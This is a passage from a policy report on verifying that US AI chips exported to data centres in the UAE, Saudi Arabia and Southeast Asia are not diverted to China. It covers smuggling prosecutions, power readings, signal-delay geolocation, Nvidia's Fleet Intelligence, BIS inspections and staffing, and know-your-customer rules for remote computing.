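Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the court will sentence him in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reports that his trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Sun's plea makes the broad outline of the scheme more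 credible, but the government still has to prove its case against Liaw and Chang.

Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Singapore is also investigating the company. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Supermicro's cooperation was limited, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

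### Power and network readings

Electricity use is harder to fake than the presence of servers in a warehouse. If a server with eight GPUs costs an assumed $350,000, $2.5 billion buys about 7,000 of them. At 10 kilowatts each, they need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is as much as a small city uses. A company that claims to run them should have electricity bills that show this much use, and the inspector can ask the utility to confirm the figures.

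The operator could say that it has not installed the servers yet. That might be true, since data centres often run late, but boxed servers are also the easiest to replace with replicas. It would be sensible for BIS to count stored chips as unverified until someone has seen them run, and to hold back further shipments if too many stay in storage.

A Taiwanese case also raises the question of whether the buyer could have run the servers it bought. Prosecutors charged eight people in August 2026 over the resale of Supermicro servers to China, according to 聯合新聞網's court report *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. Nvidia and Supermicro had sent staff to check the data centre where the buyer said it would install 130 servers. Prosecutors allege that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew the rented space could not support that many machines and hid this from Nvidia's reviewers. They also say the buyer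 passed off a price quotation as its lease. The alleged scheme failed later, when customs officials demanded an export permit for the last 56 servers and the application contained false information. One defendant, a project manager at the data centre, denies wrongdoing and says his company was only a landlord.

Checking the power supply is cheap because it takes only one visit by an electrical engineer, but it can miss small losses. If 1% of G42's 35,000 processors were removed, their estimated load of 140 megawatts would fall by only 1.4 megawatts, which normal variation in computing jobs could easily hide. An operator might also run older chips in place of the missing ones to keep power use up.

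Network equipment gives more detail, because each working server is connected to a switch that records its traffic. If a server is removed, its port stops carrying traffic. The switch records could help an inspector choose which racks to open. But the records belong to the operator, so the inspector should compare them with her own readings.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove its own location between visits, because no signal travels faster than light. The check relies on a landmark, a server in a known place that sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. If the reply takes *t* seconds and signals travel at *v* kilometres per second, the chip can be no farther away than:

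v × t ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of one millisecond limits the distance to 150 km. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which lowers the limit to 100 km. A cautious verifier would use 150 km, since a microwave link can carry a signal at nearly the full speed of light.

Real replies take longer than this minimum because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit. The verifier can subtract the fastest possible signing time but not the typical one, because a chip that signs faster than is typical could then appear closer than it is.

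These errors all make the chip look farther away, which is the method's strength. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Putting an ordinary computer beside the landmark to answer for a chip in Shenzhen would not work either, because the computer lacks the chip's key and would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the reply.

For some borders, a rough measurement is enough. China is more than 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a chip in China would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Abu Dhabi. A reply in five milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km of the landmark, which rules out China. It does not rule out Iran, whose mainland is little more than 200 km from Abu Dhabi. The distance between northern Thailand and China is even shorter. In both cases, the verifier needs a nearby landmark and a reply in not much more than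 a millisecond. Using several landmarks helps, because each reply time puts the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

For this method to work, the chip must hold a key that nobody can copy, run firmware that answers promptly and have an outside connection. Security rules that block most outside connections can conflict with this, although one narrow channel would be enough for such short messages. The landmark needs an accurate clock and a location that the operator cannot secretly change. An operator that owns the landmark could move it to China along with the chips, so the exporting government should choose the site or control the building.

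If all of this works, the result shows that the chip's key was within a certain distance of the landmark when it answered. It does not show which building the chip is in, who is using it or where it will be later. A chip that doesn't answer may have failed, lost its connection or left the country, so someone has to follow up, preferably by visiting the site.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips with the necessary keys and offers free software, Fleet Intelligence, that uses them. The operator installs a small monitoring program on each server to collect data on the GPUs and send it to a service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence is mainly for finding faults and wasted capacity, but it also gives the operator an inventory of its chips by site.

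Nvidia describes an integrity check that would help an inspector. The chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a key that Nvidia can recognise. Nvidia's service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The operator can run the check daily or on demand. A replica would fail, and so would a real chip with altered firmware.

The check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It would cover the GB300s that BIS approved for G42 and Humain, and the B200s in the Liaw indictment. It would not cover KAUST's GH200s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, or the H100s and H200s in the indictment.

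It is less clear how the software establishes location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia developed a way to estimate a chip's position from network delays and other data. Such an estimate is useful against a careless smuggler, but it gives a firm limit on distance only if the chip itself signs each timed reply. If a program on the server replies instead, an operator that controls the server may be able to interfere. Nvidia does not appear to have explained which method it uses or published a field test. A convincing test would use chips in known places on busy networks, let a skilled team try to fake their locations, and report how often the team succeeded.

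The software was voluntary at first. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would therefore do little against smuggling, since a smuggler could decline to install it. By early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings better access to its chips. On 30 November it announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. It is unclear whether Nvidia counts Core42 or Humain as neoclouds.

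TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software will help identify and locate chips during BIS inspections, and that Nvidia will also make its own physical checks after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company gave neither a start date nor the exact method for verifying location.

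Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Even if the program covered every chip, BIS would still be relying on Nvidia, which sells the chips and may not want to discover that a large customer is a smuggler. The program's source code is public, so outsiders can check what it collects, but Nvidia's servers do the verification. BIS could rely less on Nvidia by running its own landmarks and checking a random sample of the signatures.

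### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would turn some of this into law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a security mechanism for detecting diversion. Chip manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

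The committee's text allows methods other than location tracking, although supporters often describe the requirement that way. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The department could therefore choose a scheduled stock count instead of a signed and timed reply from the chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill does not require the visits to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, but the quoted definition does not prevent the department from requiring surprise visits, so whether they happen will depend on the rules it writes.

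In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that he had nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, though tracking is still untested against a determined smuggler.

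On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little, according to people familiar with the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

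The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with that deadline intact, tracking might not be compulsory until December 2027, eight months after G42's current approval expires. The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It probably wouldn't cover chips already running in Abu Dhabi or at KAUST unless they moved, so BIS would have to rely on licence conditions and inspections to track them.

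## Inspections by the exporting government and controls by the host

When a chip count is wrong or a chip stops responding, someone has to visit the site to find out why. The US government usually sends an export control officer, a BIS official posted to an embassy or consulate. The officer carries out an end-use check, like the Commerce Department's visit in the Supermicro case.

### From a shipping record to a rating

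The Bureau of Industry and Security can check a buyer before approving a licence, or check the goods after they arrive. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications.

Pre-licence checks would be especially useful for data centres, because an officer can see whether the buyer has a hall, a lease and enough electricity before the chips leave the United States. But these checks normally accompany a licence application, which exporters no longer need to file for G42. BIS can still visit G42 after delivery, since it selects both licensed and unlicensed exports for checks.

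The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. The audit concerns goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus, but the steps would be the same for a server in Abu Dhabi:

1. A specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions, and proposes a check to a supervisor.
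2. The specialist notifies the host government, the company or both. The officer arranges a date with them and the US embassy.
3. The officer visits the shipment's final destination, asks to see the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating. The supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist adds the company to a watch list and may open an investigation.

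A favourable rating means the recipient is using the item in line with the licence and the export rules. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion. An "unverified" rating means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company could not be found or refused entry.

Officers made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Checks that gave no answer were more than twice as common as checks that found signs of a violation. The favourable share of about 80% doesn't measure how many buyers comply, because BIS picked these shipments for their risk and officers can be deceived.

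The selection was also not very systematic. One specialist searched for transactions up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use BIS's main targeting guide, and they searched millions of shipping records by hand. This weakness matters less for AI chips than for most goods, since a large data centre is hard to overlook. BIS could simply put every site above a certain size on the inspection schedule.

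Poor records would do more harm. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that BIS's case system lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of them. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but could find nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip report. At a data centre, an inspector needs the previous inspector's serial numbers and rack plan to tell what has changed, and has to start the count again if they are missing.

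A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), found that some checks never took place. Of the 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved in China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in the case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the system cannot send reminders. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected to the conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of that work.

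### How far the officers stretch

BIS has posted officers to cities including Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, New Delhi, Frankfurt, Istanbul and Dubai. Findings in an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) put the total at 11 in 2025, with no officer assigned to dozens of countries. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives 12 and reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler wanted 30.

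A year later, Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. The increase may reflect new hiring, a broader definition that includes people other than export control officers, or both. But Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes the 40 extra posts in the budget request as export control officers, so the two counts probably overlap heavily.

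The number of checks has grown more slowly than the plans for the staff. The two earliest figures below come from *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

| Fiscal year | End-use checks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,033 | GAO |
| 2023 | 1,509 | GAO |
| 2024 | More than 1,400, by export control officers alone | House Rules Committee |
| 2025 | 1,840 | BIS |

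These checks cover everything from machine tools to laboratory chemicals, and BIS does not say how many involved AI chips. Export control officers made about 88% of the checks in 2025. If 12 officers shared that work equally:

1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135 checks per officer

That is more than one every two working days, including travel and paperwork. At that pace, an officer can look at one machine tool but cannot inspect a large data centre.

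If an officer needs ten minutes to open a server, test one chip and record its serial number, inspecting a sample of 300 servers would take 50 hours, or more than six working days. Inspecting every rack would take much longer. The New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* cites a preliminary agreement to export about 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE each year. At 72 chips per rack, one year's exports would fill almost 7,000 racks, and one officer spending ten minutes at each would need about 145 working days.

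Sampling makes the task manageable. If BIS wanted to sample 100 large foreign sites twice a year, it would need:

100 × 2 × 50 = 10,000 hours

An officer works perhaps 1,700 hours a year, so the testing alone would occupy about six officers. Travel, preparation and reports might double that to 12, which was roughly the whole overseas staff in 2025 but would be only about a fifth of a staff of 65.

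Cost is not a good reason to leave those posts empty. BIS asked for $301 million to fund 669 enforcement positions in fiscal year 2027, or about $450,000 per position. At that average, twelve officers would cost $5.4 million a year, about the price of 15 eight-GPU servers if each costs $350,000. Overseas posts probably cost more than the average, but that would not change the conclusion.

Kessler's complaint that enforcement resources are "spread too thin" is therefore believable, though he was asking Congress for money at the time. David Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement unit, similarly warned in February that violators exploit BIS's limited numbers by diverting more goods through more complicated networks (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

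It is hard to judge whether 65 is the right number, because GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had not shown how it arrived at its annual staffing requests. A plan for data centres would have to start with a list of sites, the hours each visit takes and the kinds of expertise required. An officer trained to find a missing machine tool may need help from an engineer to test a GPU and from another specialist to read the access logs.

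### Why the host has to agree

BIS will need the host's permission however many officers it hires, because international law bars a government from exercising its powers on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

The host government can give its consent in advance or visit by visit. Advance consent would make short-notice inspections possible, and might specify the sites, the notice period and what the officers may copy. Consent for each visit gives the host more control, and more time to warn the operator.

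An agreement for inspecting data centres has to bind both the operator and its government. A company can promise in its licence conditions to admit BIS, but it cannot waive its government's sovereignty. A government may also allow a visit while the company withholds its logs.

China, for example, controls end-use visits under a 2004 understanding between its Ministry of Commerce and the US Commerce Department. BIS sends its requests through the ministry, which arranges the visits. This gives BIS access to companies it could not otherwise inspect, but it also lets the ministry decide when officers may visit and how long they may stay.

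Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, said the ministry routinely constrained checks while she was in government and sometimes gave officers only half a day (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). Half a day may be enough to find one machine, but in a data centre, officers spending ten minutes on each server would check only about 24.

### The 2022 policy on blocked checks

On 7 October 2022 BIS decided to use two existing lists to restrict exports to companies whose governments delay inspections. Exporters dealing with a company on the Unverified List cannot use licence exceptions and, if no licence is required, must first obtain a signed statement from the company. Exporters dealing with a company on the Entity List need a licence for whatever goods BIS specifies.

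Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes a policy memorandum on checks that host governments block. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the check is still blocked after another 60 days, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

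On the same day, BIS changed the regulations so that a company could be added to the Entity List if its government kept preventing a check. BIS acknowledges in the rule text that the risk may come from the government's conduct rather than the company's (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). A committee of several US departments can add a company by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove one.

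This policy can punish an innocent company. BIS argues that it cannot tell innocent companies from guilty ones if it is not allowed to inspect them, and that the goods may be at risk either way. Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement, said the aim was to prevent diversion of US technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022). The policy also gives companies a reason to lobby their own government to allow a visit.

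The threat seems to have had some effect. BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List when it announced the policy, including the memory-chip maker YMTC. It removed about 25 Chinese companies that December after China allowed checks. BIS also approved more verifications for China and Hong Kong, up from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the policy.

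The policy does not explain the whole rise. China lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in the same fiscal year, which made travel much easier, and officers did not carry out every check that BIS approved. Delays also continued. According to Kurland (2024), BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China that had failed to schedule checks in time.

The two periods also add up to 120 days, during which a company that has diverted its chips could bring them back, borrow others or prepare replicas. A limit of 60 days may be reasonable for a ministry that receives requests about hundreds of companies. But for a few large data centres at publicly known addresses, the US government could reasonably ask for access within days.

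The Unverified List might also be a weak threat against G42. Listing a company bars exporters from using licence exceptions to supply it, but BIS exempted G42 from the licence requirement itself, so listing would not obviously stop chip shipments to G42. The exporter could ship once it had a signed statement from G42. To block the shipments, BIS would probably have to end G42's approval or put it on the Entity List, which would be a much bigger diplomatic step.

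### Counting American weapons in Ukraine

Weapons transfers are a useful precedent because the US Defense Department also has to track sensitive goods abroad by serial number. For items such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, its staff normally check every serial number soon after delivery and again each year. Recipient governments agree to this monitoring when they accept the weapons, so the department does not have to negotiate each visit from scratch.

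Even so, the inventories in Ukraine fell far behind after Russia's full-scale invasion. The Defense Department's Inspector General reported in January 2024 that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in closely monitored equipment, or 59% by value. The Inspector General cited the small number of US staff, limits on their movement and weak controls over the inventory data.

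An overdue inventory does not mean that a weapon is missing, but nobody could use the inventory to rule out diversion. The Inspector General did not investigate whether anyone had diverted the equipment. The department had also begun to let Ukrainian forces report serial numbers themselves, because Americans could not safely travel to the front. This produced more data but made the checks somewhat less independent.

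Data centres in the Gulf should be easier to inspect than equipment in a war zone. They stay in one place, they need large power connections, and newer chips can prove their identity by signing a message. Overdue inventories for 59% of the chips at a peaceful site would be much harder to excuse.

Use is harder to check, though, because a customer in another country can use a GPU remotely, whereas someone has to possess a missile to fire it. Inspectors therefore learn much less from a perfect serial-number inventory of a data centre than from one of a weapons depot.

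Ukraine also shows the limits of threatening to withhold supplies. The US government wanted Ukraine to have the weapons, so it was unlikely to stop deliveries over late paperwork. It may be similarly reluctant to withhold supplies from a Gulf ally that hosts American companies and has promised to invest in the United States.

### What host governments can police

A host government has officers, courts and customs records in the country, so it can search a warehouse or question an employee without another state's permission. Host governments have used these powers in different ways, but most of their controls are better at detecting chips leaving the country than barred customers using them online.

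The UAE has the most developed trade-control system of the Gulf states covered in this report. A 2021 federal law covers goods that could contribute to weapons programmes, and a dedicated office issues permits for their export, transit and brokering. In the July 2026 rule, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls (Federal Register). The New Lines Institute considers the system unique in the region and suggests using it to stop the diversion of AI chips.

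BIS's praise deserves some caution because it appeared in a rule meant to justify easier trade with the UAE, and BIS gave no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions to support it. The law is still valuable because it lets Emirati officers act against a broker who tries to re-export servers through Dubai, but it helps less when an authorised company keeps its servers in Abu Dhabi and sells their computing power abroad.

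In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone who exports, transships or transits high-performance AI chips of American origin must have a permit. It also reminded companies that they must give 30 days' notice before exporting unlisted goods that they know or suspect will be misused. Both measures give customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment, but neither covers who uses the chips that remain in the country.

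Malaysia plans to require disclosure of GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported in November 2026. This would fill part of this gap. If an operator imports 20,000 GPUs but uses only enough power to run 8,000, an inspector should ask where the other 12,000 are.

The figures would be less useful if Malaysia collected them only once or took them from the operator without checking. Customs and the electricity company could confirm most of them independently. The US government would benefit only if Malaysia shared the figures or acted on them itself. A monthly report would be far more useful than an annual one because the chips could leave within days.

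Singapore has relied on its criminal law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involved servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore's law minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but that their final destination was uncertain.

Fraud was a convenient charge because it did not require Singapore to enforce American export law. Singapore's government has said that it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but that it expects companies there not to use deception to evade them. This approach lets Singapore protect its reputation while keeping control of its trade policy. But fraud requires deception, so the charge would not apply to an operator that openly rents chips to a Chinese company.

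Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would instead let some data centres in the kingdom operate under the law of a foreign state. In the most far-reaching version, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use, like an embassy for data. Other versions would serve private operators and their customers.

This might reassure a foreign customer who fears that Saudi authorities will demand its data. It would not automatically help BIS inspect the chips, because American officers would still need permission to enter. The draft leaves much to agreements between the two governments, which would have to include a right of inspection. Another country whose data was hosted in a data centre might also object to American officers reading the centre's logs.

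When one state's law governs the data and another state's police control the area outside the data centre, it is especially important that the two governments agree on who responds to an alarm. American officers could ask for the logs, but only Saudi officers could search an employee's home or stop a truck at the border.

### When the host government is close to the operator

All these arrangements assume that the host government wants to find violations. That is harder to take for granted in the UAE, where the national security adviser chairs G42. Mubadala, an Emirati sovereign wealth fund, is also a minority shareholder in the company, according to *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025).

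Adamson argues that the UAE's ties to China make this more worrying. In February 2025, 140 senior Emirati officials visited China to discuss investment, including in new technologies, and Mubadala was represented. The UAE government valued its non-oil trade with China at $82 billion in 2023. An assistant minister described the UAE as a model for countries trying to navigate between the two powers.

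The evidence makes it unlikely that the UAE will cut itself off from China to please the United States. It therefore supports Adamson's recommendation to keep requiring regular reports, staff vetting and customer checks with every shipment. It does not show that G42 passed on any chips, since a country can trade heavily with China, as many American allies do, and still guard American goods.

The New Lines Institute, by contrast, treats G42's removal of Chinese hardware as proof that the UAE will accommodate American security concerns, and wants future exports to depend on how well the UAE prevents diversion. The UAE has built its economic plans around American chips, so it has a strong reason to police the companies that receive them.

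A simple example shows when this argument works. Suppose future access to chips is worth $10 billion to the UAE, and it could gain $200 million by ignoring one diversion. It would do better to stop the diversion if the chance of losing access is greater than:

$200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2%

That is a low threshold, but the UAE would lose access only if the US government discovered the diversion and then decided to punish it. If the chance of discovery is 50% and the chance of punishment after discovery is 5%, the combined chance is 2.5%. If the diversion were slightly better hidden, or the US government slightly more reluctant to punish it, the incentive not to divert would disappear.

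The example also treats the state as one person, but an official or a company executive might receive the $200 million while the whole country bears the loss. The state's interest in protecting its access does not stop an individual from cheating, particularly one who can influence the investigation.

The incentive also depends on who benefits from the breach. The Emirati government has a strong reason to catch an unknown broker who smuggles chips through Dubai, because the broker endangers the government's own access to chips and gives it nothing in return. It has less reason to expose a breach that helps its own security services. CSIS's account of DarkMatter's part in hacking and surveillance suggests that such a breach is a real risk.

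The US government also has a conflict of interest. BIS helped negotiate the AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and its annual report lists them among its achievements. If a BIS officer found a serious breach at G42, the agency would have to admit that one of these agreements had gone wrong. Inspections by a separate body, or regular audits by the Inspector General, could limit this conflict.

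#### Designing better incentives

The New Lines Institute proposes that the number of suspected diversions should influence how many chips the UAE receives in future. This would reward prevention, but it could also discourage the Emirati authorities from looking for diversions and reporting them, since each reported case could mean fewer chips. The US government could avoid this by treating cases that the UAE reports promptly much more leniently than cases that American officers discover on their own.

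The institute also suggests regular intelligence assessments, so that Emirati authorities have time and information to address American concerns. This makes sense if the suspect is a private broker, but an early warning could give a suspect at a state-linked company time to hide the evidence. In those cases, American officers should visit first and share the full intelligence afterwards.

A joint inspection would combine the strengths of both governments. Emirati officers would provide the legal power to enter, search and question people. American officers would bring the exporter's serial numbers, draw the random sample after arriving and keep their own copy of the results. The Emirati officers should answer to an authority that G42's chair does not control, although this may be hard to arrange.

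The UAE could agree to visits before anyone suspects a breach. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use the April 2027 expiry of G42's and Core42's approval to ask for standing consent to visits within a few days of a request. It could also ask for the agreement to list the addresses and name the officials on both sides who must respond to requests.

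## Checking who uses the computing power and for what

Even a perfect joint inspection would not reveal that a barred company was using G42's chips over the internet. Finding that company requires checking the operator's customers, and only the operator deals with all of them.

### How an operator checks a customer

Banks have to find out who their customers are and where the money comes from. Operators can do the same for computing power. Suppose a software company in Singapore asks an operator in Abu Dhabi for 1,000 H100s for three months. Careful know-your-customer checks (KYC) would have six steps:

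1. Identity: the operator looks the company up in Singapore's business register, confirms that the person signing may act for it, and compares both names with US lists of restricted parties.
2. Ownership: it traces the owners layer by layer until it reaches people, a government or a company that nobody controls.
3. Project approval: the customer explains what it will compute, for whom, and why it needs 1,000 chips.
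4. Access: the operator opens accounts for named employees and logs every session.
5. Monitoring: it compares actual use with the approved plan and asks about differences.
6. Reporting: it tells its chip supplier or BIS what they are entitled to know, and repeats the ownership check when shares change hands.

A shell company can pass the identity check easily, because its registration papers are genuine. Ownership takes more work. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a Cayman Islands company, which owns 60% of the Singapore customer. The Shenzhen company's financial share of the customer is:

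0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

A Shenzhen company can control a customer through what looks like a minority stake if it can outvote everyone else at a Cayman company, which in turn can outvote everyone else at the customer. Loans and informal agreements can give similar control without any shares, and they may not appear in a public register.

To check a customer's project, the operator can start with the size of the request. A thousand chips running for 90 days provide 2.16 million chip-hours, about three-quarters of what DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. A customer that says it only wants to run a small chatbot should have to explain why it needs that much computing power. The operator should also ask who will receive any model the customer trains, since a company in Singapore can train one for a client in Beijing.

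### The November 2026 rule

BIS first focused on what the computing power was used for. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A supplier still had to judge whether a particular project was dangerous. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets.

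A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of remote computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world outside the United States. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, but newer chips reach it much sooner. Nvidia rates each GPU in a GB300 rack at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP about 60,000:

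12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

That is fewer than three racks, or about 0.6% of the 35,000 processors that BIS approved for G42 in 2025. An auditor could easily miss a customer of that size in the site's total power use.

WilmerHale call the threshold notably low, and point out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much as a low-volume order. It still leaves room for serious work. At DeepSeek's reported speed, 760 chips could complete the V3 training run in:

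2,788,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours, or about five months

The limit applies to the number of chips a customer can access, however long it uses them. A Chinese company that rents 7,000 H100s for a month exceeds the limit, but one that rents 700 all year does not, even though it gets more computing done.

Lawyers also describe the limit differently. WilmerHale says BIS adds up all covered companies' access, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company. If the limit applied to each company separately, ten Chinese customers could each rent 700 H100s from the same site. A cautious operator would count the total rented by all such customers against the limit.

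#### Linked data centres and indirect customers

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because BIS counts data centres as linked if they share computing resources or workloads as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital. This rule seems harder to apply to a customer who secretly rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators. The customer might combine the chips, but none of the operators would know that the total was 1,500.

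BIS checks where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, not just where the customer is registered. It already applied this test to chip buyers and confirmed it in May 2026 guidance, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. For remote customers, BIS also expects suppliers to find out who controls them, directly or indirectly, so the 36% stake in the Singapore example would matter.

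The limit covers computing power provided "to or for" these companies. According to Holland & Knight, it can therefore apply when a customer with no Chinese owners trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. This means the operator also needs information about its customer's customers.

The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to suggest products or posts. A data centre may provide unlimited computing power for these systems if the chips do nothing else and the exporter reports this use to BIS. Someone would have to check that the customer does not also use the chips for other work, such as training a chatbot.

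#### When the operator will not answer

A supplier must obtain KYC records that show whether companies or people from the listed countries own or control any of the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight, Katten and WilmerHale write that BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information. National Law Review and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) instead describe a refusal as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve.

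The difference could matter to a supplier that gets the answer from another source, such as an outside assessor. Under either reading, shipping without an answer would be reckless.

The supplier mostly receives paperwork, so it cannot easily tell whether the operator checked who owns 500 customers or only filled in the forms. It also wants to make the sale, which gives it a reason not to look closely. An outside assessor could take a random sample of the files and trace the customers' owners again, as engineers did when they repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

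#### Chips already in the rack

The rule also affects chips that an operator bought years ago. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which needs authorisation even if the chips never move. A supplier that ships chips without needing a licence must warn the recipient about this.

Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to the covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant", but WilmerHale think it probably means the 12 million threshold. This requirement is stricter than the May 2026 guidance, which BIS said did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

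American operators are subject to the remote-access limit, but in return for the monthly reports they are exempt from the separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. Katten writes that the exempt American recipients must file these reports, while WilmerHale says the supplier must. The supplier and recipient would be wise to agree in writing on which of them will file.

The reports are not much use for finding remote users, because an American cloud company can take on a new customer in Kuala Lumpur without receiving any new chips.

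### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods within a foreign country. Renting out a chip is a service, and BIS had advised that such services were outside its rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it explicit power over remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale infer that BIS thought it needed a new law, and question whether BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule.

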